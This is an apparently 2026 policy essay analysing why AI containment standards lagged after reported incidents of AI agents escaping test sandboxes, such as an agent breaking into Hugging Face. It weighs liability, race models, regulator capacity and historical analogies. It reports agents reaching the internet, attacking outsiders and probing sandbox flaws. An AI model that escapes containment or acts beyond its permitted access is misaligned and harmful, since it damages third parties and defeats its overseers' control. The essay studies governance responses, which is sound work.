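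The law did little to close the gap in 2026. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have been liable, as the law professor Gabriel Weil argued in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* An agent's break-in is harder to fit into existing law. The main federal statute on computer intrusion requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program acted without a person's instruction, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

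Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue. A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group claims that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

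How much of the harm a developer pays for also depends on whether victims find out. Suppose a court would make it pay the full 60, but victims discover and prove only 25% of cases. The developer then expects to pay 15 and still declines to buy containment. If a duty to notify victims raised the rate to 40%, it would expect to pay 24, and containment would be worth buying.

This explanation fits the years in which developers spent more on protecting their own weights than on protecting outsiders, but it doesn't fit the case of Anthropic's open connection. In the example, checking a network setting might cost 1, so a developer that bears 15 of the harm should be willing to check. Anthropic apparently didn't check because it believed the connection was closed.

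### Rivalry between companies and with China

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

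A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and it values winning *se* more than losing to a rival. But the cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*. This gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if μ is at least *en*.

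Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 44% | 40% |

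In this example, more rivals and more hostility raise the risk. Less obviously, information about rivals' progress also raises it, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

The race model assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its precautions once and every precaution slows the team down. Frontier developers release one AI model after another, and several of them earn billions at the same time. Containment measures also vary in how much they slow development, and some barely slow it at all.

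Evidence from real people is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

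The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses. Players chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, they were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The players bore the risk themselves, so making developers pay for harm may not be enough to deter unsafe choices if they fear losing. But every pair competed under the same rules and no one played without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play competition caused.

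In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate rivalry from the problem of shared harm. Gan modeled three laboratories that choose how much computing to spend on making their AI more capable. Each wants to arrive first, and each counts only its own share of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. If one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule binds all three, it falls to about 6%.

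Gan then removes the two causes, rivalry and shared harm, in turn. On average, rivalry accounts for 65% of the difference between racing and a common rule. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, rivalry accounts for 44% and shared harm becomes the larger cause. These figures illustrate a mechanism but are poor evidence about real companies, because Gan took the main inputs from a scenario and set the strength of rivalry so that the laboratories would race at the speed the scenario assumed.

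The two causes also call for different remedies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes firms that rush to deploy even when they expect to lose money by doing so. Liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive, while sharing the winner's prize reduces the reward for being first.

Rivalry between companies explains Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unconditional promise to pause. It is a much weaker explanation for the slow adoption of basic containment, which takes far less time than a pause. OpenAI's pauses that summer contradict the strongest version of the rivalry argument, which holds that no company can stop while others continue.

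The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) may help explain the change. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, and the danger grows as their systems get further ahead of safety research. Both firms race while the danger is low, but once it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome and each has a selfish reason to hold back. The leaders of several companies endorsed a slower pace in September, soon after the incidents had made the danger harder to dismiss, though endorsing it required very little of them.

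Competition with China gives the US government a reason to avoid slowing its own companies, but the government was evidently willing to slow them when it saw a security risk. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Rivalry with China better explains why guidance on protecting model weights appeared before comparable guidance on containment. A government worried about foreign spies wants to prevent the theft of model weights, and RAND had published detailed security levels for that more than two years before US agencies published anything comparable on containment.

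### Escape seemed hypothetical

Activity on containment increased soon after the first public cases of agents escaping, as would be expected if policymakers had delayed because no agent had escaped. OpenAI published new rules 28 days after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack, six companies signed the White House accord after 70 days, and the October practices appeared after 87.

Earlier documents also show that the danger seemed remote. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic considered its next class of models unlikely to escape with their own weights. California's 2025 law did not require developers to report most escapes that caused no deaths or injuries.

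But researchers had foreseen the problem and written about containing AI for years, and OpenAI's 2023 framework included a test in which a model tried to escape with its own weights. The danger was hypothetical only in that nobody had yet had to acknowledge a containment failure publicly.

The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's developers had not anticipated that models would leave their test environment. That is hard to reconcile with the company's records, which show agents reaching the internet in May. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of "rogue" agents draws attention away from the decisions of managers who designed the test. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's conduct in June and July, but it is less persuasive about the legislators of 2024 and 2025, who had no warnings like those in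 OpenAI's records.

Developers will probably find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen another such incident. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that proving somebody could have anticipated one "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

### Nobody could measure whether a sandbox was good enough

Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. He gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether it had booked the right one, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. A hacking test that scores only the answer has the same weakness, because an agent that found the hidden text but also broke into a real company would pass.

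This explains why no official document gives a pass mark for sandboxes, and why the first attempts to grade them are so recent. It doesn't explain the lack of simpler requirements. A tester can check whether a sandbox has an open internet connection without any theory of how strong the sandbox is. A regulator could have required developers to tell victims within 72 hours, or to stop a run after a serious alert, without measuring anything.

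### Standards bodies are slow, and CAISSI is small

ISO usually schedules 18 months to three years for a new standard, because national members comment and vote on successive drafts. If ISO had started on the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it would finish between January 2028 and July 2029, and developers will have replaced their models several times by then.

CAISI, the US testing centre, could move faster, but it has little money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about 75 minutes. The British government's AISI gets about eight times as much as CAISI according to the Associated Press, and almost six times as much according to Transformer, which also reports that AISI has more than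 three times CAISI's staff.

The centre may get more money. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, told Congress that it needs the money partly because the experts it wants can easily earn more in industry. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would require.

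Congress also has to approve the funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the 2027 bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no separate figure for CAISSI. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that negotiations over 2027 funding were still deadlocked on 20 November.

The centre's leadership has been just as unsettled. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

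In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Either way, a centre that can't publish would find it hard to build the agreement among outside experts that a technical standard needs.

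Still, NIST and two security agencies wrote ten practices in less than three months once they had a reason to. Lack of capacity therefore does little to explain why there was no guidance before July. It better explains why the guidance lacks details such as pass marks and accredited testers, and why there is nobody to inspect developers. The centre also lacks authority, and $100 million in funding would not provide it. Transformer points out that neither companies nor other agencies have a legal duty to act on the centre's findings.

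### Governments preferred voluntary measures

Under two very different presidents, the US government has relied on promises from frontier AI companies instead of rules, from the commitments of 2023 to the accord of September 2026. The Associated Press reports that the Trump administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether companies keep these promises. If the government's preference for promises is the main obstacle to containment standards, an incident should lead to more promises but no law, which is what happened in the second half of 2026.

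Voluntary standards can also raise competition law concerns, because rivals have to meet and agree on limits. Gan notes that US Justice Department guidance weighs the benefits of qualifying joint standards work against any harm to competition. A shared rule about sandboxes should therefore be easier to defend than an agreement on prices or output, but companies could still reasonably want the government to write the rule.

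The main difficulty for this explanation is the European Union, which was quite willing to impose binding rules on developers. Even so, the Code that accompanies its AI Act gave little specific attention to agents that attack outsiders, probably because that danger still seemed remote.

### Outsiders couldn't see inside the laboratories

People are unlikely to demand rules against incidents they have never heard of. Anthropic's January case and the Medicare intrusion both stayed hidden from the public for months. The Associated Press also points out that companies can drop the evaluators they invite in.

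Secrecy also makes restraint between rivals harder. Fudenberg and Koh considered a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model. The longer the progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead the firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it becomes to break a mutual slowdown.

This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which information makes the race more dangerous. Teams in that older model choose only once, so a leader learns only how much safety it can give up, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching each other and can react. Neither model covers the information a containment standard would mainly require, which concerns a developer's barriers and incidents more than the strength of its AI models. A developer could share that information with an inspector without revealing to its rivals how far ahead it is.

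Visibility alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's own staff could see the warning in June, and they let the test continue.

### The case for waiting

The delay was not all negligence. There are good arguments against writing a standard before people understand the danger.

An early standard can require the wrong controls. If Congress had made RAND's security levels mandatory in 2024, developers would have spent heavily on protecting weights, which does little to contain an agent. Their lawyers might then have resisted new requirements by arguing that the developers already met the old ones.

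Standards can also favour large companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would reduce this problem, since few small companies can afford to train them.

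The third danger is false assurance. A certificate issued in early 2026 would probably have rested on the judgement of experienced testers such as Irregular, whose own test environments turned out to be open to the internet. Customers and regulators might have trusted that certificate and looked less carefully.

These arguments are strong against fixing detailed pass marks too early, but weak against a few basic duties: confirming that a closed environment is closed, stopping after a serious alert, and telling the victims. Babcock and colleagues had already asked for monitors that shut an AI down, and nothing learned since suggests that any of these duties would be a mistake. Legislators could also have given an early standard an expiry date, which would have forced them to review it.

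### Recombinant DNA and aviation

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment.

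The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976, about 16 months after the Asilomar meeting. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. In 1984 the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the four biosafety levels that laboratories still use. Anthropic later modeled its AI Safety Levels on them.

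This history weakens two of the explanations. The biologists acted before any known accident, so a danger doesn't have to be proven before people write rules about it. They also couldn't measure the risk, so they relied on expert judgement. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1979 as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than feared. Starting with strict rules delayed some research, but it didn't lock in the wrong rules.

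The biologists had advantages that AI policymakers lack. The NIH paid for much of the research and could withdraw its grants, whereas no public funder has similar leverage over frontier developers. Most of the scientists worked at universities and had no product to sell. The original guidelines didn't bind private companies, and this gap is the closest parallel to AI. Cambridge, Massachusetts, partly closed it in 1977 by making the guidelines compulsory for everyone doing the research there, including Harvard and MIT.

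The hazards also differ, because an AI model may look for flaws in its sandbox, and each new model may be better at finding them than the last. A bacterium doesn't look for flaws in a laboratory, and a containment level that works against it this year will probably work next year.

Aviation standards took much longer to emerge. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and a crash killed a passenger in 1908, but Congress did not pass the Air Commerce Act until 1926. The act had the Commerce Department license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. AI is moving quickly by comparison, with less than four years between the release of ChatGPT and the October practices.

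Market pressure for containment standards should be weaker than it was for aviation safety rules, so the AI industry could take a long time to ask for strict ones. Many aviation companies asked for federal rules because passengers would not buy tickets for aircraft they thought might kill them. Crashes were also public and killed the industry's own pilots and customers. An escaped AI agent, by contrast, can harm people who have never dealt with its developer and may never notice what happened.

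### Which explanations fit the timing

Something must have changed in the summer of 2026 to cause the sudden activity after July. Obstacles that didn't change can help explain why there is still no binding standard, but not why guidance appeared when it did.

| Explanation | Did the obstacle shrink between July and October 2026? | What it explains best |
|---|---|---|
| Others bear much of the harm | Partly: lawsuits and investigations raised the expected cost | Low spending on protecting outsiders |
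| Rivalry | Little: companies endorsed a slower pace without binding themselves | Reluctance to pause alone; early attention to theft |
| Escape seemed hypothetical | Yes | Few duties before July, and the rush afterwards |
| No way to measure a sandbox | No | Missing pass marks |
| Slow standards bodies and a small CAISSI | No | Missing detail and inspectors |
| Preference for voluntary measures | No | No US law after July |
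| Closed laboratories | Partly: companies disclosed incidents and admitted some outsiders | Late discovery of the danger |

Containment standards were probably slow to emerge mainly because escape seemed hypothetical, and secrecy kept it seeming so for several months after escapes had begun. Once the incidents were public, guidance did not become law mainly because the US government preferred voluntary measures. Both obstacles were harder to remove because developers were competing and the harm from an escape is shared, which gave them less reason to look for escapes or ask for strict rules.

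Difficulty measuring containment and CAISI's limited capacity seem to be secondary causes of the delay so far. They would matter much more if Congress passed a containment law, because someone would then have to set the passing thresholds and inspect the sandboxes.
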